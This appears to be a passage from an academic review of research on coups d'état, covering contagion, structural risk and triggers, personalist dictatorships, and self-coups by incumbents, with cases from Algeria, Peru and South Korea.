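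The best-known study in favour of contagion, by Li and Thompson in 1975, did not control for either possibility. In *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) used Powell and Thyne's data for 1950 to 2010 to retest whether successful coups abroad made an attempt at home more likely. They controlled for differences between regions and changes over time in every test, but varied the other controls and how long a foreign coup might have an influence, from one year to ten. They also tried seven ways of deciding which countries might influence each other, including shared borders, alliances, trade and language.

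Miller and colleagues produced nearly 1.2 million estimates of whether coups spread between countries. Of these, 2.1 per cent were positive and statistically significant, compared with the roughly 2.5 per cent that chance would produce if there were no effect. Most of the significant positive estimates came from models that weighted foreign coups by trade. The researchers also found no contagion in any single decade or region. Protests and transitions to democracy did spread in the same kind of test.

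They attribute the difference to who takes part. Strangers can learn from a foreign protest that people like them can act together. Officers already know how to use force and can usually talk to one another directly. Their success depends on loyalties inside their own army, and they can learn little about those from a coup in a neighboring country.

Rulers seem to respond to coups elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found that governments divided their armed forces slightly further after coups in their region. *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects* (2015) found that leaders learn about this practice, called counterbalancing, from countries with similar institutions or a similar history of coups. These precautions could hide some contagion if foreign coups encouraged officers to attempt their own but rulers reacted in time to stop them. To check this, Miller and colleagues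 looked only at countries that had not recently changed how they divided their forces, and the results were the same.

The data end ten years before the recent coups in the Sahel, so they cannot rule out contagion there. But the insurgency that spans Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger could explain most of the clustering of coups without contagion.

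## Long-run risk and immediate triggers

A long insurgency may explain why Niger was at risk of a coup, but not why soldiers attacked the palace on the night of 28 August 2026. Researchers therefore separate structural risk, the slow-changing conditions that make coups possible, from triggers, the short-term events that affect when an attempt occurs. Belkin and Schofer compare structural risk to high cholesterol, and a trigger to the exercise or stress that sets off a particular heart attack.

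### Three tests and 21 causes

Belkin and Schofer sorted 21 causes that earlier researchers had proposed into structural causes and triggers, using three tests. Structural causes change slowly, while triggers can come and go quickly. Structural causes are also more deeply embedded in the political system. Triggers tend not to produce coups in countries without structural causes. Belkin and Schofer count officers' grievances as triggers because these can arise suddenly and exist in almost every army, including those that never attempt a coup. They count legitimacy as structural because it usually takes years to build.

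| Class | Proposed causes |
|---|---|
| Triggers (7) | Officers' personal grievances; the army's grievances as an organisation; the army's popularity; shared attitudes among soldiers; economic crisis; domestic political crisis; other coups in the region |
| Both (5) | External threat; war or defeat; a foreign power's veto; the army's security doctrine; officers' political culture and professionalism |
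| Structural (9) | Weak channels for political participation; colonial past; wealth; dependence on a few exports; officers' class origins; size of the army; strength of civil society; legitimacy; past coups |

The tests can conflict. For example, the table lists the grievance of frontline soldiers in Niger as a trigger, but they had resented their conditions since at least 2025, so the grievance was hardly sudden. The third test is also hard to apply, because a researcher has to know which countries lack structural causes before checking whether a factor leads to coups there.

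### An index of structural risk

To measure structural risk, Belkin and Schofer kept only causes that had a convincing mechanism, data for every country and a known correlation with coups. Three of the nine structural causes qualified.

- **Civil society.** Organised civilians can refuse to obey plotters. In Bolivia in 1979, a union federation called strikes that sent a rebellious garrison back to its barracks. The index uses the number of memberships that a country's people and groups hold in international non-governmental organisations.
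- **Legitimacy.** The index uses two ratings, one for how openly political groups can compete and one for how stable those groups are.
- **Recent coups.** A country scores 1 if it had a successful coup in the past ten years and 0 otherwise.

The index is

risk = z(recent coups) − z(civil society) − z(legitimacy)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average. The data cover 167 states from 1960 to 2000.

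| Quarter of country-years, by risk score | Country-years | With at least one attempt | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1,366 | 6 (0.4%) | 7 |
| Second | 1,365 | 42 (3.1%) | 46 |
| Third | 1,363 | 68 (5.0%) | 76 |
| Highest | 1,369 | 174 (12.7%) | 198 |

The index still predicted attempts after Belkin and Schofer controlled for income, region, unrest, military rule, war and the number of recent coups. A rise of one standard deviation in the index nearly doubled the odds of an attempt.

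The index was less useful for warning of individual attempts. When the study treated any estimated risk above 8 per cent as a warning, the index alone predicted 55 per cent of attempts, but 87 per cent of its warnings were false. Adding the other predictors raised the share of attempts predicted to 67 per cent and lowered the share of false warnings to 78 per cent. The study used the same data to fit and test the models, so warnings about new years would probably be less accurate. Still, an index of structural risk should identify dangerous countries rather than dangerous years, and this one does so fairly well.

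The component based on past coups can change suddenly, however. A successful coup immediately adds about 2.4 points to a country's score, more than a standard deviation of the whole index, and the points disappear ten years later. The legitimacy component may largely measure democracy. Belkin and Schofer checked that it was not a proxy for civilian rule, but that check doesn't rule out a proxy for democracy, because many civilian governments are dictatorships.

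### How triggers relate to disposition and ability

Structural risk and triggers can each affect both ability and disposition. Of Finer's three sources of opportunity, Belkin and Schofer class domestic crisis and the army's popularity as triggers, and war as both structural and a trigger. Legitimacy is structural, yet it affects whether officers want to remove the government.

| | Mainly disposition | Mainly ability |
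|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | Officers have never accepted the government's right to rule | Unions and parties are too weak to resist a coup |
| Trigger | The president dismisses a general who still commands troops | The ruler dies before anyone has settled the succession, as in Guinea in 1984 |

In the earlier examples, officers needed a 0.67 chance of success and held back because they had only 0.60. Suppose officers in a second country have the same threshold but only a 0.20 chance. An event that adds 0.10 to both chances will produce an attempt in the first country and none in the second. So will a dismissal that lowers both thresholds to 0.50. Structural risk is how close officers usually are to acting, and a trigger can close the gap by changing either their chance or their threshold. (Split-population models go further and treat some countries as not at risk at all.)

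Some evidence suggests that triggers matter more where structural risk is high. Hiroi and Omori (2013) studied 152 countries in *Causes and Triggers of Coups d'état* and argue that mixed regimes are more vulnerable to begin with and react more strongly to triggering events. Hiroi and Omori (2015) found that a major policy change considerably raised the risk of a coup in countries with very unequal incomes or economies built on oil, mining or farming. They argue that the elites who lose from the change turn to a coup to limit their losses. This explanation concerns the elites' disposition to attempt a coup.

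### Elections in dictatorships

A large share of coup attempts in dictatorships come after elections. Wig and Rød (2016) argue in *Cues to Coup Plotters* that members of the elite use the results to judge how strong the opposition is. If the ruler does badly or the opposition reacts angrily, the elite may fear a revolution that would cost them their own positions. They then remove the ruler before that can happen, either as a concession to the opposition or to repress it harder. On this account, an election changes the motive for a coup, because the status quo is worth less to the elite if a revolution may soon end it.

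*From Ballot-Boxes to Barracks* (2019) emphasises opportunity instead, arguing that plotters use election results to judge whether they could remove the president without provoking popular unrest. The study tests this by comparing electoral rules. Under plurality rules, where the candidate with the most votes wins, many people vote for someone who can win rather than their favourite, so the results reveal less about real support. The winner's vote share predicted coup attempts only under other rules.

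This is good evidence that plotters learn from elections, but it does not show whether they learn about the danger of a revolution or about their own chances. Elites who feared a revolution would also learn more from sincere votes. A bad election result probably changes both plotters' motive and their opportunity.

Holding elections at all seems to lower the risk of coup attempts. Rød (2012), in *Institutions Under Authoritarianism and Coup Attempts*, found that dictatorships with legislatures, parties or elections had fewer attempts between 1950 and 2008 than those without them. This may be because secure rulers are more willing to allow these institutions. But elections could also lower long-run risk by giving rivals a share of power, even though a bad result raises the risk for a while. Knutsen, Nygård and Wig note in *Autocratic Elections* that studies disagree about whether elections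 stabilise dictatorships, and this difference between short-run and long-run effects would help explain why.

### Illness and death

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, argue that supporters stay loyal because they expect the ruler to go on rewarding them, while a new ruler would replace many of them. Let h be the chance that the ruler lives to the next period, and g the chance that a successor would keep a particular supporter. A loyal supporter then keeps his place with probability

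h + (1 − h)g

A supporter who defects to a successful rival keeps their position with probability g. Suppose g is 0.20. When the ruler is healthy and h is 0.95, a loyal supporter has a 0.96 chance of keeping their position. If illness lowers h to 0.50, that chance falls to 0.60. The ruler's illness therefore weakens the motive for staying loyal.

Because rulers hide their illnesses, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith inferred each ruler's health from the date and cause of his death. Domestic opponents and rivals were nearly four times as likely to remove a ruler in the year when a chronic illness would kill him as they were to remove a healthy ruler. But more than four-fifths of the removals in their data were regular, such as election defeats and retirements. An illness that would kill the ruler the following year raised the risk of coups, revolutions and other irregular removals by about 70 per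 cent, but this estimate was not quite statistically significant.

Their 2022 study looks at coup attempts directly. Its coefficients imply that serious chronic illness raises the yearly risk of an attempt by about six percentage points in regimes midway between the most closed and the most open, and lowers it by about nine points in the most closed regimes. The second figure is hard to believe because the average risk is only 4 per cent. The finding about mixed regimes agrees with Hiroi and Omori's, but the estimated size of the effect is doubtful.

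Illness may also create an opportunity if the ruler loses control of the palace. In 2018, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the related idea that sick rulers fall because they govern badly. Economic growth was about two points higher in the last year of a chronic illness, which counts against that idea. But growth does not measure control over the presidential guard, so illness could still make a coup easier.

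A ruler's death is less likely to trigger a coup than many observers expect. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor report that coups occurred in the year of death for only 6 per cent, or about five, of the 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They compare this with 32 per cent when autocrats left office in other ways, but many of those exits were themselves coups. The average yearly risk of an attempt, about 4 per cent, is a better comparison and suggests that death adds little to it.

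Frantz and Kendall-Taylor think that when a ruler dies in office, the surviving elites usually agree on a successor because a struggle would endanger their own privileges. In Uzbekistan, power passed smoothly to the prime minister after President Islam Karimov died in 2016. There is also a selection effect, because a sample of rulers who died in office excludes those overthrown while ill, such as Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write that Mugabe kept the army's loyalty through an economic collapse but lost it when his health declined and his wife seemed likely to succeed him.

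### Dismissals of senior officers

Dismissing an officer gives him a motive for a coup while he may still command troops. The attempts in Mauritania in 2008 and Bolivia in 2024 both followed dismissals. The officer's chance of success changes little at first, but it falls sharply once a successor takes over his unit. The risk of an attempt should therefore be highest in the first few days after a dismissal, and yearly data could easily obscure the effect.

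That may be one reason Powell found no effect of purges. Gassebner and colleagues linked purges to more attempts, but a president who dismisses a general may already have heard of a conspiracy. The dismissal may then affect the date of the coup without being its original cause.

### Naming the trigger afterwards

After a coup, researchers can easily find a recent crisis and call it the trigger. Before the army moved against Mugabe in November 2017, he was ailing, his wife was a possible successor and he had just dismissed his vice-president. A historian could call any of these the trigger. Suppose researchers accept ten kinds of crisis as triggers, and each occurs independently in a tenth of all months. About 65 per cent of months will contain at least one, so about the same share of coups will appear to have a trigger even if crises have no effect.

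Most crises of the same kind also pass without a coup, as about 74 of the 79 deaths did. Guatemalan officers seized power about two weeks after the presidential election of March 1982, but no coup followed Mexico's presidential election that July.

The objection is strong against explanations of single coups and against statistics based only on coups that happened. If dictatorships hold elections every five years, a fifth of all months fall within a year after an election, so about a fifth of coups should as well, by chance alone. But a trigger can matter even if no attempt usually follows it. Suppose the normal risk of an attempt is 0.33 per cent a month and dismissing the army chief triples it for two months. No attempt will follow about 98 in 100 dismissals during those months.

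Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that crises also pass without a coup because rulers see the danger and act in time. They therefore expect coups to be hard to predict, and their predictors explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in coups within countries. The argument is plausible but hard to refute, because a crisis without a coup can count as successful prevention and a coup as failed prevention.

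Monthly data allow a fairer test, because researchers can compare all the months after a given kind of event with all other months, whether or not a coup followed. Researchers can also tell more often whether the event or the coup came first. Belkin and Schofer left triggers out of their models partly because some records gave only the year of a protest, so a protest in the same year as a coup could have been a result of it. Short-lived effects are also easier to see in monthly data. The dismissal in the example triples the risk for two months but raises the risk over the whole year only from about 4 to 5 per cent. Johnson and Thyne's study of protest used monthly data in this way.

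The method has limits when events are rare. Among 200 dismissals, one or two would be followed by a coup attempt within two months by chance, and four if the risk tripled, a difference barely large enough to detect. Researchers also cannot tell from the order of events whether the ruler already knew of a plot. Elections are easier to study than illnesses or dismissals because their dates are public, and where the law fixes those dates years ahead, a ruler cannot easily change them in response to a conspiracy.

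## Coups in personalist dictatorships

When a dictator dismisses a general, his other allies have to judge whether it is a routine change or whether he is removing everyone who could stop him. They may be next if they wrongly assume it is routine, but if they attempt a coup over a routine dismissal, they may die needlessly. A ruler who prevails over his allies ends up with a personalist dictatorship, in which he, rather than a party or the officer corps, controls appointments, policy and the security forces.

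### Measuring personal rule

Officers governed Brazil from 1964 to 1985 and bargained over a new president every few years. Idi Amin of Uganda was also an officer, but he had many of his colleagues murdered and seldom needed to consult the rest. In *Military Rule*, Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) call Brazil's government a military regime and Amin a military strongman. For them, the best sign of a military regime is that the officer corps can enforce term limits and manage the succession. One dataset treats every dictatorship led by a current or former officer as military and has 1,737 such country-years between 1946 and 2008. Geddes and colleagues also require that other officers can constrain the leader, and their data have only 575.

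Party rule depends on a similar constraint. When the Institutional Revolutionary Party ruled Mexico, its top leadership controlled the nomination of each new leader.

Fixed regime types cannot show a ruler gaining power over time, so Geddes, Wright and Frantz later developed a personalism score from 0 to 1 that can change every year. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, lists the score's eight indicators.

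| Security forces | Party and appointments |
|---|---|
| The ruler personally controls the security apparatus | He alone controls appointments to high office |
| He has a paramilitary force or guard loyal only to him | He has created a support party |
| He promotes officers for loyalty or from his own group | He alone chooses the party's executive committee |
| He arrests or kills officers from other groups without trial | That committee is absent or a rubber stamp |

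A statistical model combines these into one number. Vladimir Putin's score, for example, rose from 0.541 to 0.606 over the 2000s.

The indicator for creating a party is ambiguous. A ruler may build a party to balance the army and depend less on his officers, but the party can also give his allies a place to organise against him. In *Personnel Management, Institutional Engineering, and Coercion*, Richter, Llanos and colleagues (2025) instead define personalisation by the steps an executive takes to gain authority or escape oversight. This definition makes it easier to separate a ruler's attempts to gain power from the power he already has.

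### A ruler who gains power in steps

Svolik (2009), in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, models a dictator who shares power with a group of allies. No court can enforce their agreement, so he can use his position to take more than his share. The allies can punish him only by staging a coup, which is dangerous, and they can observe his actions only imperfectly. They therefore tolerate some suspicious behaviour. If he takes enough power without being removed, he becomes too strong for them to threaten. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can credibly threaten a coup and "established" once they cannot.

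The plotter's inequality from earlier shows how coup risk can rise and then fall. In the illustrative values below, a successful coup is worth 10 to the allies and a failed one is worth −20.

| What the ruler has done | Value of staying loyal | Chance of success the allies require | Chance they have | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared power as agreed | 8 | 0.93 | 0.75 | No coup |
| Dismissed a few allies | 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | No coup |
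| Taken over promotions | −2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Coup |
| Built a loyal guard | −4 | 0.53 | 0.40 | No coup |
| Purged rivals and put informers in the army | −6 | 0.47 | 0.15 | No coup |

At every step, the allies become more willing to attempt a coup because they have more to fear and fewer peaceful ways to protect themselves. They also become less able to carry one out, because the ruler is purging, dividing and watching the officers they would need. In the table, their willingness rises faster than their ability falls at first, so the risk of a coup peaks in the middle. If the ruler had built the guard before interfering with promotions, the allies would never have had a good enough chance of success.

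Allies who could foresee the situation in the last row would attack at the start, when their chance of success is 0.75 and a chance of 0.47 would be enough to justify attacking. They hold back because they cannot be sure what the ruler intends. Suppose they believe he will go that far with probability r and will otherwise keep to the agreement. Loyalty is then worth 8 − 14r to them, and they attack only if r is above about 0.39. A ruler can therefore keep taking small steps as long as each has an innocent explanation that his allies find likely enough.

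Timoneda and colleagues object that many of the important steps are hard to hide. Everyone in the army notices a new presidential guard, for example. They argue that a ruler therefore needs a moment when his allies cannot respond. Sudduth, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, finds such a moment just after a successful coup, as an earlier section described. A divided army can provide another. According to Geddes and colleagues, senior officers in a disciplined army can promise the ruler that their subordinates will not rebel, which makes an agreement to share power worth keeping. If officers are split into factions, nobody can make that promise, so the ruler has good reason to find support elsewhere and play the factions off against one another.

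Baturo and Olar (2026) argue that a policy of dismissing members of the elite reduces the elite's power but increases conflict and uncertainty inside the regime, which lowers the ruler's chances of survival.

### Rulers who control the security forces

Song (2022), in *Dictators, personalized security forces, and coups*, found that personal control of the security forces lowers the risk of a coup. Song gives two reasons. Commanders who owe everything to the ruler are less willing to move against him because they expect to fall with him. The ruler also knows more about them than they know about him, which makes a conspiracy harder to organise. According to Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *The dictator's legionnaires*, some rulers also recruit foreigners, who hinder the forces' ability to stage a coup.

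The protection against coups disappears after the ruler leaves office, which suggests that it depends on him personally and not on any lasting change in the army. It may weaken before he leaves, as it did when Robert Mugabe's health declined after 37 years in power.

Military strongmen also face dangers from outside the regime. Geddes and colleagues report that insurgents, popular uprisings and foreign invasions remove them more often than they remove military regimes or civilian dictators. Amin and Muammar Gaddafi both fell this way.

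### Replacing the leader or ending the regime

A reshuffling coup replaces only the leader, as when Argentina's generals changed the heads of their own junta in the early 1970s. A regime-change coup removes the whole ruling group, as when officers overthrew the Libyan monarchy in 1969.

Kim and Sudduth argue in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* that parties and legislatures should prevent only reshuffling coups. Members of the ruling group want to keep the regime and restrain its leader. Regular meetings, such as the monthly ones China's Politburo began holding in 1987, let them watch him, coordinate against him and influence his decisions, so they have less need for a coup. An officer outside the ruling group gains little from these institutions, because a seat in a king's legislature gives him no chance of replacing the king.

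They tested the argument on 118 countries from 1946 to 2010, using a list of 310 coup attempts under dictatorships. The table converts their coefficients into changes in the odds of an attempt.

| Predictor | Reshuffling coups (117 attempts) | Regime-change coups (193 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| The regime has a support party | Down 56% | No significant effect |
| It has a legislature | Down 43% | No significant effect |
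| It has a party whose leadership is independent of the ruler | Down 76% | No significant effect |
| The ruler is a former officer | 5.5 times as high | No significant effect |
| Income per person doubles | No significant effect | Down 21% |

A support party lowers the yearly risk of a reshuffling attempt from 3.9 to 1.9 per cent. The larger effect of independent parties supports Kim and Sudduth's power-sharing explanation, because a party that merely obeys the ruler gives his allies little protection. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* also finds fewer coups and coup attempts where dictators created a party, but attributes this to the party's use as a counterweight to the army. A counterweight should work against outsiders at least as well as against insiders, so the difference in the party's effect on the two kinds of coup favours the power-sharing explanation.

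The claim that institutions have no effect on regime-change coups is weaker. Kim and Sudduth tested whether any effect was negligible, but they treated any reduction smaller than 80 per cent of the average risk as negligible, so a party that halved the risk would qualify. Their estimate for parties is compatible with anything from a fall of about two-fifths in the odds to a small rise. The coding adds some uncertainty too, because coders had to judge what the plotters of failed coups would have done if they had won.

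Personalism seems to change the kind of coup that plotters attempt. PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics* summarises a 2022 article by Chin, Escribà-Folch, Song and Wright, based on about 45,000 observations of dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. At low levels of personalism, insiders replace the leader in reshuffling coups. At middle levels this becomes harder, and plotters turn to regime-change coups. At high levels any coup is too risky, and rivals increasingly resort to assassination.

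The move from coups to assassination is useful evidence about willingness and ability. An assassin doesn't need a tank battalion or the support of other commanders. If opponents of the most personalist rulers still try to kill them, personal rule has probably reduced the opponents' ability to organise a coup more than their wish to remove the ruler. This evidence is not conclusive, because the assassins may be different people from those who would have led a coup.

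These results seem to conflict with Kim and Sudduth's. An independent party is a sign of low personalism and is associated with fewer reshuffling coups, yet reshuffling coups are typical of low personalism. Juntas may explain this, because a junta without a party can score low on personalism, and its members command troops but have no peaceful way to replace their leader. The much higher risk of reshuffling coups under former officers fits this.

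### Failed coups as openings

A failed coup gives a ruler both a reason and a chance to take more power. It reveals who his enemies are and usually destroys their organisation, leaving them unable to resist him. It also frightens allies who stayed out of the plot, because a rival faction nearly took their places. They may then accept a stronger ruler as the lesser danger and become less willing to resist him.

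Timoneda and colleagues tested whether rulers gain personal power after surviving a coup attempt, using 139 failed coups and personalism scores for dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010. A ruler's score rose by an average of 0.06 in a year when he survived a coup attempt and by 0.009 in other years. His score was about 0.07 higher in the three years after a failed coup than in the three years before. Over whole tenures, the estimated effect was closer to 0.05 and at best barely statistically significant. Either the gains fade or other rulers make the same gains more slowly.

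To better estimate the effect of surviving a coup, the study compared 23 rulers who survived one with 39 periods of rule that had a successful coup but no failed one. The comparison rests on the idea that luck partly decides which coups succeed. The study weighted the comparison cases so that their scores followed a path similar to the survivors' before the coup. A year after the coup, the survivors' scores were 0.06 higher than the comparison group's. The method cannot remove every difference between the groups, because rulers who survive may have been stronger in ways the score does not capture.

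Rulers' control increased more over the security forces than over the party. Failed assassinations and outbreaks of civil war produced no comparable increase. This counts against the idea that rulers take more control whenever they are afraid, since an assassination attempt should frighten them just as much.

Within days of a failed coup in March 1971, Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone brought in Guinean troops to protect him and paid his loyal soldiers to accept being disarmed. Eleven days after the attempt, he proposed a new paramilitary force. His score rose from 0.25 to 0.59, far more than the average increase, so his case illustrates how the process works, but not the size of the typical increase.

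Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell argued in 2016 that failed coups can instead push rulers to liberalise. Some rulers may well do so, but on average these scores move towards personal rule.

### Ben Bella and Boumédiène

Within three years, one Algerian ruler fell to a coup and another survived a coup attempt. Ahmed Ben Bella fell in 1965 to Houari Boumédiène, his vice-president and defence minister. The coup was bloodless, and Colonel Tahar Zbiri's support was critical to it. In Svolik's terms, Ben Bella's dictatorship was still contested, because the men who could remove him controlled the army.

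Boumédiène at first shared power with a Council of the Revolution, in which 22 of the 26 members were army officers. Zbiri took command of the army, and his faction gradually came to control the council. In June 1967 Boumédiène started making important decisions in the cabinet, where he had a majority, and refused to convene the council, where Zbiri could have outvoted him. Zbiri protested, and on 10 December Boumédiène dismissed or reassigned five council members, including Zbiri's deputy. Four days later Zbiri sent tanks towards Algiers, but he had overestimated his support, and gendarmes and air force units loyal to Boumédiène stopped them.

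The attempt came when the account predicts, after Boumédiène had closed off the peaceful remedy and before he controlled the army. But nothing about it was secret, so hidden steps cannot explain how he survived this stage. The loyalty of other units and Zbiri's misjudgement explain his survival better. If the tanks had reached their targets, he would have fallen while consolidating power.

The dates also show a problem with the statistics on failed coups. Boumédiène's score rose from 0.43 before the attempt to 0.59 afterwards. Researchers record the scores as of 1 January each year, so everything he did between June and early December 1967 first appears in the score for January 1968, about two weeks after the coup failed. Some of the increase may therefore have come before the coup and helped cause it. Timoneda and colleagues checked for reverse causation by shifting the date of the coup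 by one to three years, but this cannot rule it out over a few months because the scores are yearly.

The failed coup gave Boumédiène a new opening, which he used to abolish the general staff, take personal command of the armed forces and purge former guerrilla leaders. The council had shrunk to 14 members by 1970 and to eight by 1978, when he fell fatally ill, still in office.

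## Self-coups and gradual power grabs by incumbents

Boumédiène already ruled Algeria in 1967 when he stopped convening the council that could outvote him. Elected leaders sometimes sideline parliaments and courts in a similar way. In a self-coup, a sitting executive illegally seizes extra power, for example by sending troops to close the legislature. In executive aggrandizement, a term the political scientist Nancy Bermeo used in 2016, an elected executive gradually weakens the checks on his power, often through formally legal steps.

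### Where one shades into the other

Self-coups and aggrandizement can both produce a president whom nobody can restrain, but Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, distinguish them by legality, force and speed. A president who attempts a self-coup breaks the law and uses or threatens force against another branch of government. In aggrandizement, the president has his party vote him new powers, stretches lawful emergency decrees, or calls a referendum on a new constitution.

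Researchers disagree about which power grabs by incumbents count as self-coups. John Chin and Joseph Wright, who helped build the Colpus dataset, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that they leave out Evo Morales's escape from Bolivia's term limits in 2017 because the procedure was constitutional. Zhu, in a thesis on coups and "autocoups", includes legal manoeuvres if they keep a leader in power beyond his original mandate, such as Vladimir Putin's move to the prime minister's office in 2008. But Zhu excludes seizures of power that do not prolong a mandate, and so dates Alberto Fujimori's autocoup in Peru to the 1993 constitution, which let him run again, rather than to his closure of Congress in 1992. That seems a poor rule, since Congress was closed in the meantime. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, finds no consensus even on where and when self-coups have happened.

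Standard coup data omit both self-coups and aggrandizement because Powell and Thyne list only illegal and overt attempts to unseat the executive. If a president packs the courts and cancels an election, their data can still show no coup attempt that year, so a forecasting model trained on those data is not trained to predict such power grabs.

### Why an incumbent would try

The plotter's inequality applies to incumbents if we redefine its terms slightly. V is now the value of ruling with fewer checks, C is the loss from a failed attempt, and S is the value of obeying the law. In the table, V is 10 and C is 20, as in the earlier examples.

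| What the incumbent expects if he obeys the law | S | Chance of success he requires |
|---|---|---|
| Another term | 8 | 0.93 |
| A comfortable retirement when his term limit arrives | 3 | 0.77 |
| Defeat at the next election and the end of his career | 0 | 0.67 |
| Prosecution and prison once he leaves office | −15 | 0.17 |

Fear of prosecution has the largest effect because it makes leaving office nearly as bad as a failed self-coup. This is a problem for countries that punish former leaders. Harsh sentences for a failed self-coup should deter honest presidents, but a president who has already committed serious crimes may expect prison whatever he does.

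A hostile legislature can also make S lower. Pion-Berlin and colleagues cite Gretchen Helmke's argument that self-coups become more likely when the stakes are high and a president cannot make a deal with the legislature, or wrongly believes he cannot. Over half of the attempts by elected leaders in Chin and Wright's data target the legislature or the courts. About 40 per cent aim to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office.

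Relatively few of these attempts concern term limits, although Zhu lists evading them among the most common methods of staying in power. The difference comes largely from the definitions, because leaders usually change term limits legally, as Carlos Menem did in Argentina in the 1990s and Paul Biya did in Cameroon in 2008. A leader facing a term limit has years to amend the constitution, while one who has just lost an election has only weeks, which probably makes illegal methods more tempting.

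### Whose obedience he needs

A president's order to close a legislature has no legal force, so legislators and judges have no reason to comply. He may also have no troops who answer to him personally. Pion-Berlin and colleagues therefore regard the armed forces as his most valuable accomplices. They found that military backing distinguishes successful self-coups from failed ones. They criticise Helmke for leaving soldiers out of her account, in which a president who attacks another branch risks impeachment or an adverse court ruling. He can ignore both if the army is willing to enforce his orders.

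An incumbent has an advantage over ordinary plotters because he already heads the chain of command. Officers routinely follow his orders, and one who refuses risks his career without knowing whether his colleagues will refuse too. In the coordination game described earlier, most units therefore start on his side.

The president's party also matters because its legislators can provide the votes to confirm his new powers or remove him. Chin and Wright report that most failed self-coups collapse when military and party elites defect. Large protests and foreign condemnation can encourage such defections.

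### Counts and success rates

The available lists differ widely in size because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright | Self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Self-coups and attempts under all regimes, recoded from the Cline Center's list | 1951–2021 | 31 |
| Goldsmith | Self-coups under all regimes, checked against eight datasets | 1950–2022 | 147 |
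| Baturo and Tolstrup | Incumbent takeovers under all regimes, sudden or gradual | 1918–2019 | 495 |

The last and largest list is in *Incumbent takeovers*, for which Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) combined eleven datasets with their own research. They define a takeover as an event in which a ruler significantly reduces the constraints on his power, whether he is an elected leader like Viktor Orbán of Hungary or a dictator like Xi Jinping of China. The list contains 495 takeovers by 279 leaders, many of whom did it more than once. It excludes failed attempts because they don't reduce constraints, so it cannot provide a success rate.

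Chin and Wright report that more than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeed, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found a similarly high success rate for self-coups under dictatorships (18 of 21), but a much lower one in democracies. Both attempts under parliamentary governments succeeded, but only two of the seven in presidential democracies did.

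Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement about democracies. If the true success rate were 80 per cent, four or fewer successes in nine attempts would occur only about one time in fifty. The two teams' rules for what counts as a self-coup probably matter more. Chin and Wright include many attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections, while Pion-Berlin and colleagues require coercion against another branch of government. Elected leaders may often succeed against opposition parties or in manipulating elections, but much less often when they confront a legislature directly.

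Even a true success rate of 80 per cent would not mean that a typical president could carry out a self-coup. An incumbent has years to choose when to act and can sound out his generals in private meetings that arouse no suspicion. If they refuse, he can drop the idea, and it will not appear in any dataset.

### Different causes and different timing

In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) tested whether military coups and takeovers by incumbents follow the same pattern. He summarised the results in *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014). Of 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008, 55 came from military coups, 27 from takeovers by the executive, and eight from civil wars and popular uprisings. Poverty and a stagnant economy raise the risk of both coups and takeovers, but the other predictors differ. Coups are most likely in former military dictatorships, while takeovers are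 more common in new democracies that have a presidential constitution or are rich in natural resources.

After about two decades of democracy, the yearly risk of a breakdown through a coup falls from about 1 in 33 to 1 in 200, but Svolik found no comparable fall in the risk of an incumbent takeover. At the higher rate, a democracy has a 46 per cent chance of falling to a coup within twenty years, and at the lower rate about 10 per cent.

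This makes sense in terms of willingness and ability. Officers in an old democracy may have come to accept civilian rule, or may expect everyone else to defend it. Either would protect the government from them, but would do less to stop a president who already has a legal claim to obedience. Natural resources could increase both an incumbent's willingness and ability to seize power, since they make office more valuable and provide money to reward supporters.

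But a moderate decline in risk would be hard to detect with only 27 takeovers over two centuries. Chin and Wright also think long experience of democracy does protect against self-coups, which they say are rare in established democracies. The two views are compatible if a long democratic tradition prevents sudden seizures but not gradual ones. Svolik's takeovers include both kinds, and two of his examples, the takeovers by Putin and Hugo Chávez, took years.

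These totals understate how much incumbent takeovers matter now. According to Chin and Wright, self-coups have replaced ordinary coups as the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s, and a third of all self-coup attempts by elected leaders took place in the decade to 2024.

### Peru in 1992 and South Korea in 2024

Fujimori and South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol both faced legislatures that their parties did not control. On 5 April 1992 Fujimori dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and began to rule by decree. The armed forces publicly backed him, and troops kept legislators out of the Congress building. Opinion polls showed that most Peruvians approved.

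At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, Yoon declared martial law. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* quotes the decree, which banned all activity by the National Assembly and put the media under military control. According to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*, Yoon claimed that "anti-state forces" behind the opposition were paralysing the country. Armed soldiers and police blockaded the Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and within hours voted to end martial law. All 190 members present supported the motion, including 18 of the 108 from Yoon's own party.

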